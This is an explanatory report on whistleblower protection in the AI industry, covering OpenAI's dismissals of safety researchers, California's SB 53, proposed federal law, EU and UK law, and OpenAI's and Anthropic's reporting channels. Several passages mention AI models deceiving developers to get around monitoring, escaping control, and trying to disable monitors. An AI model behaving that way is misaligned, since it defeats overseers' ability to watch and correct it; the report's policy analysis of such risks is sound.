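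After OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals, Wang warned colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that they could be dismissed next, "without being told why", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". His remark appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece co-written by AIWI's founder. OpenAI has repeatedly denied dismissing the three employees for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR.

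So far, the evidence that employees are deterred from speaking out is testimony, much of it from people who have left and are angry with the company. thezvi noted that current OpenAI staff had offered no comment. They may have been afraid, but they may also have agreed with the decision or followed a lawyer's advice. thezvi argues that staff would need to see that dissent was at worst neutral for their careers. Comparing the later promotions and pay of people who had objected to launches with those of similar colleagues who hadn't could show whether it was.

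A company or an independent auditor could gather better evidence by counting signed objections in safety reviews, reports through internal channels and requests to speak to outside evaluators, both before and after a dismissal. Comparing the change with that at another company would help to separate the effect of the dismissal from that of industry news. If signed objections fell by half at the company that dismissed someone and by a tenth at a similar company over the same months, the dismissal would be a plausible cause of the difference.

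If signed reports fell just after a company paused training, staff might have become less willing to give their names, or the pause might have given them less to object to. Anonymous reports could help show which explanation is right. If staff simply had fewer concerns, both signed and anonymous reports should fall. If signed reports fell while anonymous ones rose, staff would probably still be worried but less willing to be named.

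## Which disclosures does the law protect?

An employee who has just seen a colleague lose his job may still speak up if she is confident that the law would protect her. Her protection depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells and what she can recover if the company punishes her anyway. She has to meet all the conditions of a single law. A safety tester with proof of a serious violation gets no protection if she reports it to someone the law doesn't list. Even if she meets every condition, the remedy may be too small or too slow to help her.

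Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for the AI industry, so staff in the United States rely on state law and on federal laws written for other purposes. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (archive copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

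The law gives its widest protection to covered employees, whose jobs make them responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft injures someone or causes a loss of property. They also include a loss of control that injures someone, and harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

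It is unclear how many people this definition covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives a broad reading that covers anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading covers only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most staff in safety-related work are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. An employee near the boundary might not find out whether she is protected until she has lost her job and sued.

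A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
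- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- escaping the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude some large dangers. If a criminal directs a model to attack hospital computers, the second category doesn't apply, no matter how many patients die. Hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not count either, because they don't come from a single incident. LawAI points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

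To report a danger under SB 53, the researcher who thought the monitoring was too weak for a launch would need reasonable cause to believe that the weakness created a material risk of a catastrophe on this scale. She may know how often the monitor fails but have no good way to estimate how many people a failure would hurt.

She may do better by reporting a violation. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If the framework promises a working monitor before any launch, launching without one breaks the law. An employee who lost an argument about such a promise may therefore have a violation to report. But she has none if the executive followed the framework and judged the risk differently. A company also has a reason to keep its framework vague, because vague promises are hard to break. SB 53 limits this by listing ten topics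 that the framework must address and by requiring the company to justify any material change within 30 days.

### What SB 53 gives a covered employee

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list leaves out reporters and outside evaluators. For reports of catastrophic risk, it also leaves out the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports.

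The company may not use a policy or contract to prevent these reports, and it must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice at work, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send covered employees a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. A company that chooses written notices has to decide whom it considers covered, and someone who doesn't get one may wrongly conclude that no law protects her.

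Large developers must also have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The law doesn't define "reasonable" or explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

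An employee may use this process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Suppose she sincerely misreads a test result and reports it anonymously, and her manager works out who she is and demotes her. According to LawAI, she used the process legitimately but would have no claim under SB 53.

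If she has a claim, she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. This makes hidden motives less of a problem. In the earlier example, a company dismissed six of 50 objectors when two dismissals would have been normal, so the chance that any one of the six was dismissed in retaliation was about two in three. A court would want evidence about the individual, but a two-in-three chance of retaliation favours her at the first step, and a one-in-three chance of an innocent explanation falls far short of the company's standard.

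A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company while her case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the court has to consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company may still dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

An employee who wins her lawsuit can recover her legal fees. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's publication and reporting rules, but the maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, according to LawAI. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $10,000 in about ten minutes, so the employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat than the fine.

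Starting in 2027, the attorney general will send the legislature and the governor yearly reports that cover only the disclosures from covered employees that his office has reviewed. These reports must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. The public can't obtain the employees' disclosures through a records request. But LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the attorney general's channel to be anonymous or confidential, so employees have to rely on the office's own practice.

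### Protection for reporting a broken law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. They can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. They can also tell a public body conducting an investigation or hearing.

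Even a salesperson can use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53, because it is a violation of the law. SB 53 bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The salesperson could report a false claim that the company had tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. If the company had made no such claim and broken no other rule, she could not use section 1102.5 to report the danger that the model could help with such weapons.

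SB 53 also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee can report a failure to do this and describe the incident in that report. LawAI observes that companies therefore have a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, since an employee who doesn't know may go to the attorney general unnecessarily.

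The main gap is that section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect only employees, although AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would take a considerable risk by speaking out on that basis.

### What federal securities law adds

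The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules, including those who tell only a supervisor. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the law may cover employees of publicly traded companies with AI products. It is therefore more likely to protect an engineer at Google or Microsoft than one at a privately held company.

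The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets employees who face retaliation go straight to federal court and recover double back pay, but only if they have reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on this limit in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, said he lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected securities violations, but he had not told the SEC.

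Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the SEC, although most companies want staff to raise concerns internally first. An employee who tells her manager first must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, if her company is public, until she also goes to the SEC. In the earlier formula, Dodd-Frank therefore reduces C for going outside but not for trying the internal channel first.

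The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the SEC, applies before anyone has disclosed anything. The OpenAI whistleblowers relied on it in 2024. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the research group CARMA, emphasises that the SEC doesn't have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. It can act against a contract that every employee has signed, even if nobody has tested it.

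### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to deal with the problem.

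The bill covers violations of federal law connected with AI and security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. In his memo, Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign agents, which is close to the second category. Under the bill, he would not have needed to argue that poor security was illegal.

A third category is a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger doesn't have to involve 50 victims or one of SB 53's three kinds of harm. LawAI considers this category the bill's most important feature because it would let an employee report a danger without identifying a broken law. Courts that apply the same test to federal employees have considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. General unease about the future of AI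 would fail this test, but a log showing that a monitor had repeatedly missed attempts to disable it would have a better chance of passing.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the company's response, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. A company could also cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. This is a particular problem for people who have lost an internal dispute, because their companies usually did respond. The executive who approved the disputed launch had read the researcher's memo and weighed it against other evidence, and he would call that an appropriate response.

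The objection is slightly overstated, because the bill protects information that a person "reasonably believes" shows a violation. The researcher wouldn't have to prove that the executive's response was inadequate. But she would still have to defend her opinion of both the danger and his decision, and he could use her memo to show that he had considered the problem.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. Nobody could sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement.

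The bill doesn't pay whistleblowers a reward. That may limit its effect, given that Dyck, Morse and Zingales found much stronger evidence for rewards than for job protection in their study of corporate fraud.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is not law. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. On 5 November, Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending.

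### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Another bill in Congress could weaken California's protections. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. It would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The office of one cosponsor, Lori Trahan, said the bill would federalize frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

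It is unclear whether this would affect SB 53's whistleblower provisions. They are in California's Labor Code, while the transparency rules are in its Business and Professions Code, so Congress could replace the rules and leave the whistleblower provisions alone. Covered employees could then still report catastrophic dangers. But much of what SB 53 added for other staff is the ability to report violations of the transparency rules, which they would lose if those rules no longer applied.

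A federal replacement could restore some of it. If Congress passed both bills, breaking the new national rules would violate federal law, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover anyone who reported it. Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI with whistleblower protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later split the draft into separate bills, so Congress might pass the freeze without the protection.

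### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and people who work for a company's suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives whom the company might punish in a whistleblower's place. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she can go to a public authority without telling her employer. If the employer then harms her, it has to prove it had other reasons.

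The Directive also protects some public disclosures. Someone can go public if she has told an authority and it hasn't acted in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

Under EU law, a researcher needs to point to a breach of the law to be protected, but the AI Act makes a breach easier to identify than American law does. The Act requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher who thinks a model's monitoring is inadequate could argue that the company has failed in this duty, although officials might accept the company's judgement that the monitoring is adequate.

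The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, months before the legal protection began. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the tool, describe it in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. The Directive requires recipients to acknowledge reports within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch want similar deadlines for American agencies because they think the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen.

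An OpenAI employee in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, but if she is fired for reporting, she might struggle to get her job back. The EU Whistleblower Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, and a California court would not normally apply those laws to a dismissal in California.

The general terms of Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 suit the AI industry quite well. The Act covers disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety and about breaches of legal duties. The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show one of these and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind in London would not need to find a broken rule or estimate whether a failure could kill more than 50 people.

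British law sets stricter conditions for disclosures made further outside the company. A worker can most easily claim protection for telling her employer. To report to an official regulator, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter is within that regulator's area. The conditions are strictest for going to a newspaper. She must not be acting for personal gain, she needs a good reason for going outside, such as an earlier report to her employer or a reasonable fear of retaliation, and a tribunal must find the disclosure reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters. The Act cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, and compensation for unfair dismissal over such a disclosure has no upper limit.

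### Four disclosures compared

The table shows how these laws apply to four people. In the American columns, all four work in California. In the European and British columns, they work in Europe and Britain respectively, and the first two report to a suitable public authority.

| Disclosure | California law | Federal bill, if passed as introduced | EU Directive | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covered employee reports a false safety statement to the attorney general | Protected | Uncertain; depends on whether it also breaks federal law or involves a serious danger | Protected if it concerns a breach of the AI Act | Probably protected |
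| A contractor makes the same report | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee | The same uncertainty, but the bill covers contractors | Protected on the same condition | Often protected; depends on her working arrangements |
| A researcher tells an outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Usually not protected | Protected only under strict conditions |
| An engineer tells a reporter | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the conditions for going public apply | Protected only under strict conditions |

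The covered employee is in the best position. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the safety statement was false. The federal bill might add little to her protection because the ban on false safety statements is a state rule, though a statement that deceived customers or investors could also break federal law. Whether the bill covers reports to a state attorney general is also debatable, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state officials explicitly.

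The contractor could send the attorney general the same document. His office could investigate it just as easily and fine the company just as much, but she could lose her contract for sending it. She might ask a covered employee to make the report for her. The federal bill doesn't explicitly protect people who help someone else with a disclosure. Gitau and colleagues also want to close this gap.

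A company may approve a researcher's conversation with an evaluator and later decide that she said too much. None of the American laws discussed here would then give her a claim based on what she told the evaluator. The European and British laws are more flexible, because a company can name an outside organisation in its own reporting procedure, and a report through that procedure counts as internal.

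She may still have protection for telling her manager the same thing, since each disclosure counts separately. This could matter for someone like Balesni, who took his proposal on monitoring to a senior executive and a board member. Both might be permitted recipients, but a proposal for companies to avoid certain designs isn't clearly a report of a specific danger or a violation, so it might not be protected even if the recipients qualified.

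If the engineer emails executives about a violation and they ignore her, California law may protect the email. It would not protect her if she gave the same email to a newspaper, and the company could cite the leak as a legitimate reason for dismissing her. If she went to the attorney general first, the law would protect that report but not the leak. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

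### How much should the law protect?

There is a reasonable case for narrow coverage. If every employee and contractor could take confidential information to anyone they chose, companies would struggle to keep their model designs from rivals. People whose job is to assess catastrophic risks are also likely to understand those risks best, which LawAI considers an advantage of SB 53's approach.

Secrecy better justifies restricting who can receive a report than who can make one. A contractor who sends a trade secret to the attorney general creates no more danger than an employee who sends the same file. California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on, while a newspaper has no such duties. The state could extend both rules to contractors' reports.

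Broader coverage could also bring more unfounded reports. As an invented example, suppose 200 safety staff send ten reports a year, of which five are well founded. Protecting another 4,000 people brings in 40 more, of which four are well founded. Officials would now have to read five times as many reports to find nine real problems instead of five. Whether broader coverage is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how many experts the agency has. If it can properly investigate only ten reports a year, the extra 40 might make it miss some of the original five problems.

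Companies would also have to notify more people and defend more dismissals. California already presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, and Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the federal bill. An employee who expects a poor performance review could exploit this presumption by reporting a concern the week before. The company could overcome it if it had kept good records of her work.

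AIWI argues for broader coverage, starting with evaluators. A METR employee might discover that a company had reported only its favourable test results. The company doesn't employ her and may not pay METR, so the federal bill would probably not cover her if the company retaliated by pressing METR to take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

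The early history of Sarbanes-Oxley is good evidence that narrow wording can defeat a law's purpose, and that correcting it can take more than a decade. Senators Chuck Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries that year, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). The number of dismissals doesn't show how many of those employees had a valid complaint.

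Two AIWI publications from July 2026, both co-written by Ganz and Koch, differ on whether the law should protect disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if official reports had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They argue that this could be an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely as long as insiders could raise the alarm. Ganz and Koch advised against adding such a provision to American law because it would be unprecedented there. Europe's rules show that a legislature can draft workable conditions, but not that Congress would accept them. Adding them could reduce support for a stalled bill.

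Other proposals concern remedies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court doubled an engineer's lost salary but excluded equity, she would recover between 86% and 112% of a year's total pay for each year out of work. She could also have lost several years of unvested shares that had risen in value, which the award would not cover. Gitau and colleagues therefore ask Congress to include equity explicitly. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and prison terms for managers who knowingly retaliate.

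Even generous compensation may come too late for someone on a work visa. Under the federal bill, she might have to wait 180 days to go to court, long after the usual 60-day limit for finding a new sponsor. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work while her complaint is pending if she can make a credible case that the company retaliated. For the junior employee in the earlier budget, that would help more than doubled back pay.

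None of these changes would make an agency act on what it learns. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a catastrophic risk unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A covered employee could therefore report a dangerous launch to the attorney general and keep her job, but the launch could still go ahead.

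## What reporting channels do AI companies offer?

A company's leaders can stop a risky launch, while California's attorney general may have no power to do so. An internal channel is a company procedure for raising concerns outside the ordinary line of management. An employee who uses one may reach someone who could delay the launch the same day. That person may also have approved the launch, so the channel's usefulness depends largely on who reads her report and what they are required to do with it.

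### One report at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) says it launched its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That October, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, which let officers, employees and contractors report concerns to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, and some categories went directly to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about "business or policy decisions", including launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject. The researcher who was overruled on her launch could therefore have had her complaint sent back to the people who overruled her. The policy set no deadlines, offered no appeal and let the company decide whether to give any feedback.

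The 13-page version that OpenAI (2026) issued in January is better for an employee worried about weak monitoring. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which it defines as good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Weak monitoring is one of the examples, so she can report it without alleging that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI prefers that she raise it in ordinary discussions, but she can go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or anonymously through the Integrity Line.

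Compliance then consults people who know the subject to find out whether "the right decision makers" acted on enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the launch was a business decision in which the appropriate people took part. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance promises to tell an anonymous reporter when it has finished, but it sets no deadline. The reporter has no right to appeal or to be heard by the board committee.

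When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks the investigators for conflicts of interest. The investigators collect documents and interview the people involved, and the person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. If the complaint was about retaliation, OpenAI may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

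The label on a report therefore matters, and it can depend on something the reporter doesn't know. Breaking OpenAI's own AI safety policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional, a condition missing from the 2024 list of examples. Suppose a team skips a test that the *Preparedness Framework* requires. If the team did so knowingly, the report should lead to an investigation, but if it misread the schedule and broke no law, the report gets only a review. Someone outside the team can rarely tell which it was without an investigation.

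The new version is also weaker on anonymity in one respect. In 2024 OpenAI forbade its staff to try to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. In the main text of the 2026 policy, OpenAI leaves out that ban and says instead that it can't access metadata that would identify the reporter. This helps against technical tracing, but a manager could still guess who made a report if, for example, only three people had seen the test result it describes.

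The policy also allows staff to report to government agencies or Congress without telling OpenAI first, but it does not list outside evaluators or reporters as permitted recipients. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. OpenAI had put both in writing nine months before it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, which gives the company's account some support. But the examples don't specify which channels OpenAI had approved, or what an employee assigned to work with METR could discuss with it. They are also consistent with the researchers' claim that OpenAI was still writing the relevant rules.

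### One report at Anthropic

Anthropic published a policy in December 2025 for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other misconduct fell under unpublished policies. Staff can report anonymously through a system called NAVEX. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about him.

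The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives staff a choice of recipients for their reports, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though not necessarily one from outside management. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and record its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including those management found unsubstantiated. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and it may also tell the public.

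Awkwardly, the officer who receives reports of RSP breaches also approves decisions to develop or release models and decides how to interpret the RSP. If the researcher believes he approved a launch by misreading the RSP, she can ask for a board member instead. But if he read it correctly and accepted a risk she thinks is too high, she has no breach to report, because the RSP leaves that judgement to him and the chief executive.

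Anthropic employees can also tell the board that a risk is too high without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The company writes regular Risk Reports on its models and asks staff to criticise the drafts. At least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions. The chief executive and the officer send their decision and the staff's criticism to the board, with a copy to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of the directors.

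The board normally sees a critic's objections only after management has approved the report. It has to approve the report itself only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already about as dangerous as Anthropic's. The RSP also doesn't promise critics anonymity or a reply.

Anthropic has also committed not to use non-disparagement clauses that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must let staff disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI's old exit agreements did not allow this.

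The table compares the two procedures at OpenAI with the one at Anthropic.

| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | Anthropic, breach of the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy; breaches of AI safety policies only if illegal or intentional | Any good-faith concern that the technology could cause harm | Possible noncompliance with the RSP |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
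| Independence from management | Company investigators, after a check for conflicts; serious cases may go to the Audit Committee | Compliance and subject experts; the board committee only if Compliance sends it there | An executive; a board member if the report concerns the responsible officer |
| Response deadline | Acknowledgement in two business days, update in 30 days | None | "Promptly" |
| Former staff | Only in the EU | Only in the EU | No explicit commitment in the RSP |
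| Contractors | Yes | Yes | AIWI found the extent unclear |
| Published usage figures | No commitment | No commitment | No commitment; the board gets quarterly updates |

The *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, sets a stricter standard for deadlines. Its best answer describes a company that acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, the employee may go to the board or to a regulator. OpenAI's misconduct procedure meets the first two deadlines, but its procedure for safety concerns meets none.

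### The companies that publish less

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found partial information about other companies' policies. Alphabet's code of conduct covers staff at its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Meta's code refers to a whistleblowing policy, and the company has an integrity line. xAI answered the institute's questions about its system. In a later edition, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy that was not public.

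The index did not grade Microsoft. The best evidence about Microsoft's channels is still Shane Jones's account of reports that may never have reached the product team. Jones's account is one employee's experience from early 2024, and the company may have changed the process since.

American law requires listed companies to give staff a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting and auditing, so Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must have at least this channel. But an accounting channel may have experienced staff and good procedures and still have nobody who can assess a complaint about an AI model.

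In July 2025, AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign that asks all the companies to publish first their reporting policies and then figures on how their reporting systems work. These figures include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often people who report suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are. The campaign now has more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics.

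AIWI welcomed Anthropic's decision to publish its policy without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to. By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs. Alphabet and Meta did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would. One company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

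### How far to trust AIWI's reviews

AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed what seven leading companies disclose about their reporting procedures and found that the procedures vary widely in what they cover, how they protect staff from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are. The published policies show the same variation, even within OpenAI, where a reporter's protection depends on which procedure she uses.

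AIWI's most detailed work is on OpenAI. With help from lawyers and academics, it assessed the company's 2024 policy on raising concerns against the EU Whistleblower Directive and principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It then discussed its criticisms with OpenAI, which said a revision was already under way. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) concludes that the revised policy at least partly addresses eight of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical.

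AIWI is too generous in one of those three. It credits OpenAI with deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving updates, but OpenAI promises these only to people who report misconduct, not to employees worried about a dangerous model, the group AIWI most wants to help.

AIWI's remaining criticisms are stronger. The policy has no appeal procedure, no commitment to publish figures and little detail on how independent Compliance is. It also omits the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, although AIWI accepts that OpenAI may provide them in practice. A company's promise not to retaliate may also be impossible to enforce in court, because American technology companies usually employ staff at will.

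Outsiders can't rank the companies' reporting systems without seeing their policies. AIWI argued that companies with unpublished policies were unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI, but a company may keep a good policy private out of habit or on a lawyer's advice. OpenAI published its own policy after a scandal, so publication is weak evidence that its system was the best.

AIWI also warns insiders that reporting internally may increase their risk, and says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. The risk this implies depends on how many whistleblowers start that way. If 95% of them do, they are no more likely to suffer retaliation than those who go straight outside. If 75% do, the share the SEC gave for its award-winning insiders, their risk is about six times as high. A higher risk would be unsurprising, since managers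 can only punish people they can identify. But the 95% figure alone can't show how much higher the risk is, or whether reporting internally caused it.

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, because the company's lawyers act for the company. This was a particular problem under OpenAI's 2024 policy, which gave the legal team a large part in handling reports. Compliance now coordinates reports, but AIWI couldn't tell how independent it is of Legal or senior executives.

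### Misconduct and disagreement

Misconduct investigators compare what someone did with a rule. If a manager is accused of falsifying a test result, an investigator can look for the original data. It is much harder to investigate whether a 2% chance of a serious failure is too high, because two honest experts can agree on the 2% and still disagree about whether to launch. Under OpenAI's policy, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong" if the decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated.

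There is a reasonable case for this. Staff who lose an argument may be wrong, and if all of them could force a new decision, the company would have to decide every contested launch twice. The second decision might rely on compliance officers who know less about the model than either side.

OpenAI's review of safety concerns falls somewhere between an investigation and a new decision. Suppose the researcher's tests show that the monitor misses 30% of a model's misbehaviour, but the executive received a summary that put the figure at 3%. Compliance could discover the error and send the matter back to the executive. If he had seen the correct figure and approved the launch anyway, Compliance could close her report, even if she is right about the danger. In the earlier formula, the review therefore raises s, the chance of changing the decision from inside, mostly for people whose evidence was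 lost or distorted before it reached the decision-maker, and less for people whose evidence the decision-maker saw but found unpersuasive.

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack seem to have been in the latter position, since executives put the release schedule first. A reviewer who asked only whether the right people knew about the problem would have found little to object to, but one who also asked whether the schedule was a good enough reason might have taken the matter to the board committee. The policy allows Compliance to do that but gives it no test for when it should.

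Anthropic's reporting channel takes only suspected breaches, so an employee has a reason to describe her disagreement as a breach. She might argue that a risk assessment was too poor to meet the RSP's requirements. The investigator may find that the team completed every step and close the case without considering whether the risk was acceptable. Her colleagues would also have had to answer an accusation of wrongdoing, though she only wanted a different decision. Giving feedback on Risk Reports suits her better, if she is willing to sign it.

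### What insiders know about their channels

A reporting procedure helps only the employees who know about it. In an AIWI survey that Koch described on The Cognitive Revolution, 55% of respondents didn't know that their company claims to have a whistleblowing policy, or didn't know where to find it. Most had received no training on it, and some were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. About half doubted their ability to judge whether a risk was serious, which could keep them quiet even at a company they trusted.

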